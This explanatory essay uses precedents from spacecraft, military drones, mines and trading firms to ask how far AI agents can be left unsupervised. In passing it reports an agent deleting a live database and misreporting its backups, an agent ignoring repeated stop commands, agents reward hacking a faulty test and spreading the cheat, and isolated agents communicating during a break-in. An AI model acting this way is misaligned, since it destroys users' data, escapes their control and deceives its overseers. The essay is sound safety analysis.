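The terrain warning is one remedy from cockpit automation that is supported by accident counts. According to the FAA, the United States averaged 2.8 crashes into terrain a year in the five years before 1975, when the country began to require the system on large airliners. There were five such crashes in the next four years and three in the 1980s. Air traffic control also adjusted its procedures to suit the warnings, which may explain some of the decline.

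After the Strasbourg crash, the A320's display was also changed to show a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300". This makes pilots much less likely to confuse a descent rate with a descent angle, although the effect would hardly show in an accident rate. The inquiry also proposed showing the chosen rate or angle on the main flight display and giving pilots a picture of their vertical path.

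For an agent, the closest equivalent is to have the surrounding system enforce the mode instead of relying on the model. After the deletion, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the live database while the editor keeps using the development one. If the agent forgets or misreads an instruction in the editor, the live data is no longer directly at risk, so the user does not have to know whether the agent remembers it. The separation protects only against the hazard Replit foresaw. SaaStr doubted that the planning-only mode, announced at the same time, would enforce a code freeze.

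An agent should have a stop button that ends the program, because the model has to interpret any command typed into the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting the contents of a user's Gmail inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

Reports could work the same way. An ordinary program could read the system's logs and show which database the agent is connected to, what it has changed, and whether a backup exists. The user could still ask the agent for an explanation and check it against this independent record. In Lemkin's case, an on-screen list of available backups would have immediately contradicted the agent's message.

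Measures meant to improve the user's attention have less evidence behind them. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that help overseers regain their grasp of the situation, Passi and Singh want builders to help users connect a finished result to the work that produced it, and Simkute and colleagues recommend continuous feedback. The first two papers also recommend deliberate pauses in the work so that a person can inspect it. These ideas come mostly from research on older automation and from fieldwork with small groups. A firm could test them by giving half its staff the agent's own summary and the other half a display built from logs, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

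The history of terrain warnings suggests a limit on how often a safety system can interrupt people before they reject it. Air Inter tried a terrain warning system in 1976 and 1977 and rejected it, mainly because it gave too many false alarms, and French rules did not require it. None of the airline's aircraft had one in 1992, which in the Commission of Investigation's view deprived the crew of Flight 148 of a final warning. The false alarms were a real fault in the early versions, which engineers later improved. Agents that pause too often for approval risk the same reaction, and users already tend to approve requests without reading them.

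## Spacecraft, military drones and driverless mines as precedents

An agent that stops to ask for approval needs someone who can answer quickly. A Mars rover can't work that way, because a radio signal from Earth can take about twenty minutes to reach it. People have run machines without close supervision for decades in space, in war and in mines, and these are probably the best precedents for an agent that works through the night on the systems a company's staff and customers are using.

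Four conditions have helped make unsupervised work by machines tolerable, though few machines have met all four. The machine has little around it to hit, people have rehearsed its commands, it has a safe state to fall back on, and its owner can accept losing it.

### Safe mode, step by step

Most spacecraft monitor their own readings for signs of trouble and enter safe mode when they find one. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, describe safe mode as a state in which the craft turns off nonessential equipment but keeps enough power, a tolerable temperature and the ability to receive commands. Braun (2016), in *Self-Aid in Space*, compares it to a wounded soldier who stops the bleeding and waits for a surgeon.

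1. The craft detects that a reading has left its limits. For example, it may be turning away from the sun, which would drain its batteries.
2. It drops its schedule and switches to a simpler way of steering, which uses fewer parts and keeps the solar panels facing the sun.
3. It turns off equipment in a planned order, starting with the scientific instruments and spare transmitters.
4. It keeps its command receivers on, whatever else it has to turn off.
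5. It waits, and turns nothing back on until controllers have found the fault and sent the order.

Braun thinks all of this should work with the main computer switched off, since the computer's software may have caused the trouble. She acknowledges that the waiting rule is controversial, because many satellites can now repair minor faults themselves. She replies that repair software has bugs too and can't anticipate every fault.

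Spacecraft routinely enter safe mode. Pujari and colleagues drew on a database of 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. The usual result is lost work. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that the Juno probe entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025 while passing Jupiter, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

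People can still make a good safe mode fail, as they did with the solar observatory SOHO. NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* (2013) describes how the control team rewrote a command script to reduce wear on one of the craft's gyroscopes, which sense rotation, but left out the step that would switch that gyroscope back on. Another mistake made a second gyroscope twenty times too sensitive, and that error sent SOHO into safe mode on the evening of 24 June 1998.

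The controllers fixed the sensitivity but did not notice that the other gyroscope was off. Procedure required them to check it and to study the data SOHO had stored before shutting down, but they did neither because they were short of staff and in a hurry to resume scientific work. SOHO entered safe mode twice more in the next five and a half hours. When the two gyroscopes gave conflicting readings, the manager concluded that the working one was faulty and had it shut down, and the craft spun out of control. Engineers took three months to restore it.

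SOHO had recovered from safe mode four times before. Leveson writes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the official inquiry concluded that earlier recoveries had made the team overconfident.

### Software in charge of Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing it along with 11 other new technologies. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids to help the craft navigate. One part of the program turned the goals into a schedule, another carried out the schedule, and a third worked out what had failed. Unlike today's agents, Remote Agent reasoned from rules and models that engineers had written.

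*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the most realistic test equipment ran no faster than the real spacecraft, and that the experiment's team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of these machines. The team therefore ran hundreds of unusual situations on less realistic simulators, which exposed more than 800 bugs in six months, and reserved the realistic equipment for the expected course of events. It also held two dress rehearsals with the people who would be in the control room.

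As the flight approached, a board had to approve every change to the software, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests. There was no time to retest everything after each fix, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and plan the flight to avoid triggering it. As a last resort, either the controllers or the craft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command.

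Remote Agent took control on 17 May. The next morning it failed to switch off the engine on schedule. Two parts of the program had stopped, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* why testing missed the fault. Part of the program could check for messages, find none and start waiting, but miss a message that arrived between the check and the wait. The error depended on exact timing, which more than 300 hours of system tests never produced. Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in a different part of the program by using a tool that works through every possible order of events. That method needs code simple enough to model, so it offers little help in checking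 a language model's decisions, although engineers could use it on the ordinary software around one.

The controllers used simple commands to inspect the stalled program and then ended the run. The team soon wrote a patch, but the project refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough. The team spent the night designing a new six-hour run in which the fault was very unlikely to recur. That run completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives on the Friday.

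The experiment did not lead NASA to put more spacecraft under autonomous control, at least at first. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called it a technical success but a "political disaster", and described it as the last time an interplanetary craft had been under fully autonomous control.

### A spacecraft that could not take orders

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, in April 2005 to approach an old military satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. Controllers had no way to switch DART off. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers gave DART no way to receive commands because they thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy.

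One of DART's satellite-navigation receivers gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The team knew about the bug but had never installed the fix, and its preflight simulator modelled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. In flight, the navigation software's estimates repeatedly disagreed with its measurements, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. DART wasted fuel correcting errors that did not exist, and the controllers could see this but could not intervene.

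DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres before it could start measuring its distance from MUBLCOM accurately, but it missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, it could steer accurately towards the satellite but had no reliable measure of its distance. Its collision avoidance system came on 83 seconds before impact but relied on the same faulty navigation data. DART hit MUBLCOM at a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

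Although DART's cost rose from a proposed $47 million to $110 million, the loss was tolerable. NASA had chosen it as a high-risk demonstration, nobody was aboard, and MUBLCOM had already finished its main mission and resumed working after the collision. But DART's collision avoidance shows a risk of having one program watch another, since a safeguard that uses the same information as the system it guards is likely to fail at the same time. Claude Code's checker partly avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's own explanations.

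### Five losses and what they had in common

Leveson compared five spacecraft accidents from the 1990s in which software played a part.

| Accident | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Guidance software from the older Ariane 4 shut down both the main computer and its backup about 37 seconds into the flight |
| SOHO, 1998 | A rewritten script left a gyroscope switched off |
| Milstar satellite, 1999 | An engineer entered a wrong constant, and the rocket left the satellite in a useless orbit |
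| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | A file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, and the craft flew too low into the atmosphere |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | The software probably mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up |

In all of them, the computers did what people had designed or told them to do, so most engineers would call these interaction accidents. Spare equipment did not help. The Ariane 5's backup computer ran the same software as the main one, received the same unexpected number and shut down in the same way.

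Leveson found that people had usually seen signs of trouble. Before the Milstar launch, a guidance engineer noticed that the rocket's instruments did not register the Earth's rotation. She left a voice message with the contractor's engineers and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The contractor's engineers never spoke to her directly, and the launch went ahead. The office in charge had decided that its software was mature and had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994.

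Leveson chose accidents that involved software, so her cases cannot show that interaction accidents are becoming more common. They are more useful as evidence for checking software before launch. Controllers had little or no chance to correct a rocket in flight or a lander in its final descent, and the Ariane and the Milstar were lost because of faulty numbers and code that engineers could have tested on the ground. A firm that leaves an agent working overnight is in much the same position, because its last good chance to catch a bad instruction is before staff go home.

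### Driving on Mars

Rover teams have handled the delay differently, by letting the rover stop whenever it is uncertain. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, farther than any other vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that it drove itself for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rover Opportunity. The share depends on what counts as self-driving. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 75% of the distance driven up to December 2025 to the mode in which the rover steers around obstacles, and 23% to a mode in which it follows a route sent from Earth.

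Even in the more independent mode, people choose the destination and mark areas the rover must not enter. The rover compares photographs to measure how far it has actually moved, which shows whether its wheels are slipping. If it can't match enough features between photographs, it ends the drive and waits.

In late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that this check failed 34 times, 42% of all such failures in the mission. After two drives had ended early, the drivers turned off the usual response to a failure and required only one successful check every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the ground was firm and the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres. A user who switches off an agent's approval requests because there are too many of them seldom has a comparable engineering limit to rely on.

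Until this year, the rover also had to stop when it became unsure of its position, which it could misjudge by up to 35 metres after a long drive. It now locates itself by comparing its photographs with a map taken from orbit. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), this calculation runs on a commercial processor with some damaged memory. As a safeguard, the processor repeats the calculation, and one of the rover's main computers checks that the results match.

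On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude images and lessons from years of driving. Claude wrote the route as commands in the rover's programming language, then criticised and revised its work. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, reviewed them and made minor changes before sending them to Mars. One change was at a narrow gap between sand ripples, which were clearer in ground-level photographs Claude had not seen.

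Two drives are too few to judge Claude's reliability as a route planner with much confidence. The procedure is more informative, because Claude never controlled the rover. Claude produced a fixed set of commands that people could rehearse and correct, and the rover could still stop by itself.

### Drones that nobody is aboard

US military drones have crashed more often than comparable piloted aircraft, and the armed forces accepted this partly because a crash does not kill a pilot. The figures are rounded and based on reporting by the Washington Post in 2014 and, for the Global Hawk, by Bloomberg in 2012. They count the most serious accidents, those that kill someone, destroy the aircraft or cause damage above a set cost.

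| Aircraft | Period | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | 14 |
| Predator | From 2009 | 5 |
| Reaper, its larger successor | Years before 2014 | 3 |
| Global Hawk, a high-altitude spy drone | Up to 2012 | 15 |
| F-16, a piloted fighter | Years before 2014 | 2 |

The Predator's accident rate fell by almost two thirds as crews gained experience. Part of the fall may be due to a change in accounting, because in late 2009 the armed forces raised the damage threshold for counting an accident from $1 million to $2 million. The Global Hawk's rate is less certain than the others because its small fleet had flown few hours.

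The Post attributed the crashes to mechanical defects, pilot error, the crews' poor view of their surroundings, and unreliable radio links. In more than a quarter of the cases it examined, the link had failed around the time of the crash. Confusion over controls also contributed. In 2006, the pilot of a border patrol Predator B in Arizona switched to the camera operator's console after the pilot's console froze. A lever there that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine, and its position cut off the fuel.

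A drone that loses its control link follows a preprogrammed route, often circling until contact returns. This is a weaker safe state than a spacecraft's because the drone eventually runs out of fuel. In 2009 an Air Force fighter shot down a Reaper that had stopped responding over Afghanistan and was heading for the border.

A high crash rate can be acceptable when the aircraft is relatively cheap and has no pilot aboard. Suppose a Predator costs $4 million and a fighter $30 million, and every serious accident destroys the aircraft. At 14 accidents per 100,000 hours, the Predator costs $560 in lost aircraft per flight hour. At 2 accidents, the fighter costs $600, and its pilot may die. This calculation leaves out the risk to people on the ground. The crashes the Post counted had killed none of them, but this was partly luck, since some of the drones came down near homes and roads.

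### Patriot batteries in 2003

Most of the conditions were missing for the US Army's Patriot missile system. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and recommends or launches an interceptor. In its automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it, because an incoming missile can leave the crew only seconds to respond.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

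On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the crew responding to what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but didn't order them to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready, which makes this a case of mode confusion.

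In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software. Trusting it made sense in a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly aircraft than missiles, even a small rate of misidentification was likely to cause friendly shootdowns.

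Holding fire would not have made the crews safe either, because a real missile might have killed the people the battery was protecting. The crews were formally in charge, but they had neither the time nor the independent information to overrule the machine.

### Driverless mines in Western Australia

Rio Tinto began running driverless trucks at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2008, and other mining companies followed. People also use the roads in a working mine, and the trucks weigh hundreds of tonnes when loaded, so a collision with a car could easily kill its driver.

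The companies solved this mainly by controlling the area. The trucks run only in marked zones, on roads that staff have drawn in the control system. Anyone driving into a zone needs authorisation and a vehicle that broadcasts its position, so the system can route trucks around it. A truck slows or stops if it detects an obstacle, and stops if it loses contact with the system.

The state's mining regulator has published reports on what still goes wrong. In August 2014 a driverless truck collided with a water cart, a vehicle that wets the roads to keep down dust, after the cart's driver turned across the truck's path at an intersection. The truck detected the cart and braked but could not stop in time. Both vehicles were working, and the harm came from how they were coordinated. The regulator's report faulted the way the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system, and the cart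 driver's awareness of the truck's planned path.

The regulator's 2015 code of practice therefore treats traffic, training and change control at a driverless mine as just as important as the vehicles. This approach seems to work reasonably well, but the regulator's reports describe individual incidents and don't give an incident rate to compare with that of mines that use drivers.

Rio Tinto's iron ore trains have run without drivers since 2018, on private lines through sparsely populated country. In May 2024 one hit stationary wagons left by a broken-down train. Locomotives and wagons derailed, but nobody was hurt.

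An empty site also helps when other safeguards fail. In November 2018 the driver of a crewed BHP ore train climbed down to inspect a wagon, and the train rolled away without him. It ran for 92 kilometres until controllers in Perth, over 1,000 kilometres away, deliberately derailed it. They could do that because nobody was beside the track.

### Which conditions each machine met

| | Little nearby to hit | Rehearsed commands | Safe state | Affordable loss |
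|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Yes | Yes, but tests missed a timing fault | Yes, one command returned control to the ground | Partly, since the probe still had an asteroid to visit |
| DART | One old satellite | Partly, with a flawed simulator | Yes, but it relied on bad data | Yes |
| Perseverance | Yes | Yes | Yes, it stops and waits | No |
| Predator and Reaper | Mostly | Partly | Limited by fuel | Yes |
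| Patriot | No | For a different kind of war | No | No |
| Driverless haul trucks | In controlled zones | Mapped roads | Yes, they stop | Yes, unless they hit someone |

A system that meets three of the conditions well can make up for lacking the fourth. NASA could not replace Perseverance, so the rover's drivers rehearse every route and let it stop often. The armed forces accepted a high crash rate in drones that were fairly cheap and carried nobody. The Patriot met none of the conditions fully, and it killed three allied airmen in eleven days. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest what to ask before letting a machine run unsupervised.

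### The same conditions on a company's live systems

A retailer might have an agent merge duplicate records and correct addresses in its customer database overnight, with nobody watching. Whether this is sensible depends on how far the retailer can reproduce the four conditions.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to empty space is a restricted test environment, a copy of the database with no connection to the outside world. An agent can do no harm there as long as the copy really is separate. Space stays empty by itself, but a test environment loses its isolation as soon as somebody leaves a live password in it or connects it to the real database. Replit's preview version was connected in this way. The larger limitation is that work on a copy is of no use until someone applies it to the original.

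The mine is therefore a better model than the spacecraft for much of this work. The retailer could lock each group of records while the agent is changing it, so that employees and other programs can't edit them at the same time, just as the mine allows only authorised vehicles into the zone. This has the same weakness as the mine's system, because someone has to keep an up-to-date list of the database's other users.

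Rehearsal carries over well for planned work if the retailer rehearses the commands rather than the agent, which may act differently on the next run. The agent can write a script that merges the duplicates, as Claude wrote the rover's commands. The staff can run the script on the copy, check that no customer is missing, and then have an ordinary program run the same script on the live database.

Rehearsing on a copy can fail if the copy differs from the real system. Remote Agent's first plan in flight did not match the one from its ground tests because a file listing the asteroids was different. That difference was harmless, but a month-old copy of a database may lack the records that cause trouble. Rehearsal also suits only work that people can plan in advance, whereas an agent that answers customers' emails has to respond to messages nobody has seen yet.

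A safe state is hard to arrange because stopping is not always safe. If the agent is moving 10,000 customers to a new system and stops after 6,000, the retailer has two incomplete lists and may not know which customer is on which. A database transaction can prevent this by making a group of changes take effect all together or not at all, but it does not cover changes outside the database, such as a parcel that has already shipped.

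Braun's other rules apply more directly. The mechanism that stops the agent should work without the model, just as safe mode should work without the main computer. It should record what the agent was doing, and the agent should not restart itself. The lesson of SOHO applies to the staff who find the agent stopped in the morning. If the work is late and they restart the agent before reading the record, they may turn a harmless pause into a loss.

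Backups and undo keep losses tolerable. Suppose the retailer takes 2,400 orders a day, evenly around the clock, and backs up its database every midnight. If the agent destroys the database at a random time, the retailer loses 1,200 orders on average and 2,400 at worst. Hourly backups would cut the average to 50. The agent must not have access to the backups, or it could destroy them too.

Slow damage is worse in this respect because it is harder to notice than sudden damage such as a drone crash. If the agent corrupts a few addresses every night and the retailer notices after 40 days but keeps backups for only 30, every backup will contain corrupted addresses.

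Restoring a backup can't undo some mistakes, such as sending the customer list to the wrong person. A payment to a fraudster or an insulting email to every customer is nearly as hard to take back. For these actions, the retailer has to rely on the other conditions or keep a person in the loop. For example, it could hold outgoing messages until morning to give staff time to step in, which a rover's drivers don't have because of the distance.

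The hardest jobs are those in which waiting is dangerous, as it was for the Patriot crews. An agent that defends a company's network may have seconds to act, and an intruder benefits if the agent stops to ask for approval. But most of the activity on the network comes from the company's own staff, just as most of the aircraft over Iraq were friendly, so an agent that is slightly too suspicious will mostly shut them out. The company can still choose which actions the agent may take alone. For example, it could let the agent lock an account for an hour, which is easy to reverse, but require approval to delete one.

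## How far one failure can spread

A company that lets its security agent lock accounts but not delete them limits in advance the harm a wrong decision can do. In plants and aircraft, much of that limit is physical. A chlorine tank cannot release more chlorine than it holds, and an airliner crash seldom kills many more people than are aboard. An AI agent's worst case depends instead on its permissions and on what people have connected to the systems those permissions cover. Anthropic notes that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

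Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests judging an agent by the stakes of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and its "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or keep a memory between sessions. An agent's list of permissions is the closest equivalent to a plant's inventory of dangerous materials, but it can understate the danger. For example, an agent that can read an employee's email can often get into the employee's other accounts, because password reset links arrive by email.

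### Copies that fail together

The damage from a plant accident usually stays near the plant, but thousands of firms may run agents on the same model. A flaw in that model could make many agents fail together, which is called common-cause failure. This kind of failure occurred on the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup computer shut down for the same reason as the main one.

Engineers usually keep units apart so that one failure does not spread to the others. Data centres, for instance, store copies of the same data on different racks and power supplies. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that separation is harder for AI agents, because several agents that vote on an answer may all have used the same corrupted search index or faulty tool.

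An average failure rate can hide the risk that many sessions fail at once. Say a hypothetical vendor's customers run a million agent sessions a day, and on average 1 in 10,000 fails. The failures could be independent, or they could come from a shared flaw that only an unusual event exposes, such as a scam email with hidden instructions that reaches thousands of firms in one morning.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
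|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Every session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing | On 1 day in 1,000, a tenth of all sessions fail, and on other days none do |
| Average failures a day | 100 | 100 |
| Failures on a typical day | About 100 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst day in 1,000 | About 130 | 100,000 |

With the shared flaw, the vendor has a 69% chance of seeing no failures in its first year. Test results are misleading in the same way. If sessions were independent, three clean days of testing would amount to 3 million clean trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in a million. With the shared flaw, each day is closer to a single trial. Three clean days could not rule out even a 50% chance of failures each day, since that would still produce three clean days in a row one time in eight.

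The expected loss would be the same in both columns if every failure caused the same loss, but failures that happen together usually cause more. If the vendor and its customers can repair 500 failures a day, they can fix independent failures as they occur, but 100,000 at once would take them 200 days. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem during a power cut, when they received too many requests for help from its cars. A shared flaw therefore supports the claim that accidents become more severe, mainly because it makes the worst day worse rather than the typical failure.

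### How alike the copies are

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents got the same forecasting questions wrong. Statisticians can convert such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For agents using the same model, the correlation ρ was about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 68% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

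Using different vendors helps less than one might expect. With models from different families, ρ fell to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The problem may also grow, because research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

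People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other, then ran every version on a million random tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

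Redundancy still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 of the million tests on average. When Ron and colleagues grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the average fell to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if the versions had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one test in a million. A firm that assumed independence would underestimate its failures by a factor of more than 100.

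### The Flash Crash

The closest older cases come from financial markets, where programs with access to a whole market can do great harm before anyone can step in. The programs in those cases had much narrower tasks than an AI agent, but similar reach and speed.

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report's account. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. The contracts fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

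The fall had already spread to individual shares. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets.

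Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse. In their account, unrelated programs set each other off, which makes the crash the kind of interaction accident that Perrow's theory predicts for tightly coupled systems.

The harm was partly reversible. The exchanges agreed to cancel every trade in that period, across 286 securities, whose price was at least 60% above or below the earlier one, so someone who had sold at half the earlier price still bore the loss.

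### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 began with a technician copying new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Nobody checked the eighth server, which still had an old function on it. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on that function. Knight had earlier moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

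In 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The firm lost more than $460 million, or over $2 million per order. Before the market opened, the systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but nobody acted on them.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not linked to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. The 212 orders therefore had little to do with the size of the accident, which grew mainly because no automatic control restricted the system's access to the market.

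The exchanges did much less to undo the Knight accident. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reports that they cancelled trades in only 6 of about 148 affected stocks. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" across the market. Other firms had to rescue Knight. In a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012), Schapiro said that safeguards introduced after the Flash Crash, including automatic halts in individual shares, had helped to limit the damage. Whether people can reverse an action thus depends on rules and on who would pay, as well as on the technology.

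An AI agent usually takes seconds or minutes per action, so someone supervising a single agent has more time to respond than the people supervising Knight's software had. A company can lose that advantage by running thousands of agents at once.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pass faults to each other, since an agent that receives another's work may accept a mistake in it as fact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which agents planned, carried out and reviewed a task in turn. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

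Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad behaviour spreads in the same way. Reward hacking means getting a good score by a route the task setter did not intend. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid's instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and an agent could stop and report the problem instead.

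Agents working alone cheated about 7% of the time. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, and in some experiments connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the latest work of six neighbours.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it and almost always rejected it | 34% |
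| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Other agents copied the cheating even when it was caught. In the networks, which started with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the neighbours' influence. All the agents in a network worked on the same problem, and if a problem is easy to cheat on, both an agent and its neighbours will cheat more often. Vaid avoided this difficulty in the experiments that changed only the record, and still found large effects.

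Other results suggest that the spread has limits. All the networks used a single OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the network agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Warnings from honest agents also cut cheating from 30% to 12%. But a cheat did more damage once the system had accepted it, and 82% of agents then cheated even after a warning.

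Cheating on a programming test does little harm in itself, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Real deployments may differ, but keeping agents apart is not always simple. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated in the case that led to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What people can undo

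Most agent actions today are easy to reverse, and Anthropic found that only 0.8% of those in its data looked irreversible. In the same data, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. If agents without a visible safeguard took irreversible actions as often as the rest, about 1 action in 600 would be both irreversible and taken without a visible safeguard.

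This is good evidence that the typical agent failure is mild, but weaker evidence about the worst one. Claude rated each action separately, so the figure misses harm that builds up over many steps. Renaming one file is easy to undo, but if an agent wrongly renames 10,000 files over a month, nobody may know the old names. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where undoing work is routine. Partnership on AI lists payments, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible, and these are common in the sales, finance and customer service work that agents are starting to do.

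### Limits for one firm and for all of them

A firm can reduce its worst-case loss by narrowing an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent that pays invoices can draw on an account holding $3 million. If the bank limits the agent's payments to $50,000 a day and the firm checks the account every evening, the most the firm can lose before somebody notices falls from $3 million to $50,000. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked the same way if it had been able to stop trading.

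A limit for each firm does not cap the total loss across firms. If 1,000 firms use the same agent with the same $50,000 daily limit, a flaw that affected all of them on one day could cost $50 million, even if every limit worked. The SEC faulted Knight for having no automatic limit across the whole firm, and an AI vendor would need something similar across all its customers. It could, for example, count payments to new accounts and pause them everywhere if the number suddenly jumped. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend similar short pauses for markets. Pausing invoice payments would do little harm, since they can usually wait an hour, but pausing an agent that answers emergency calls would do more.

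### One fix for every copy

Running the same model everywhere also has an advantage, because a vendor can correct every copy at once. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for well over a year after its crashes, whereas an AI vendor could replace a faulty model overnight. A fix made after one customer's accident could protect all the others without any action on their part.

The same route can carry a mistake to every customer, as Knight's attempted repair showed. While the faulty server was still sending orders, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew.

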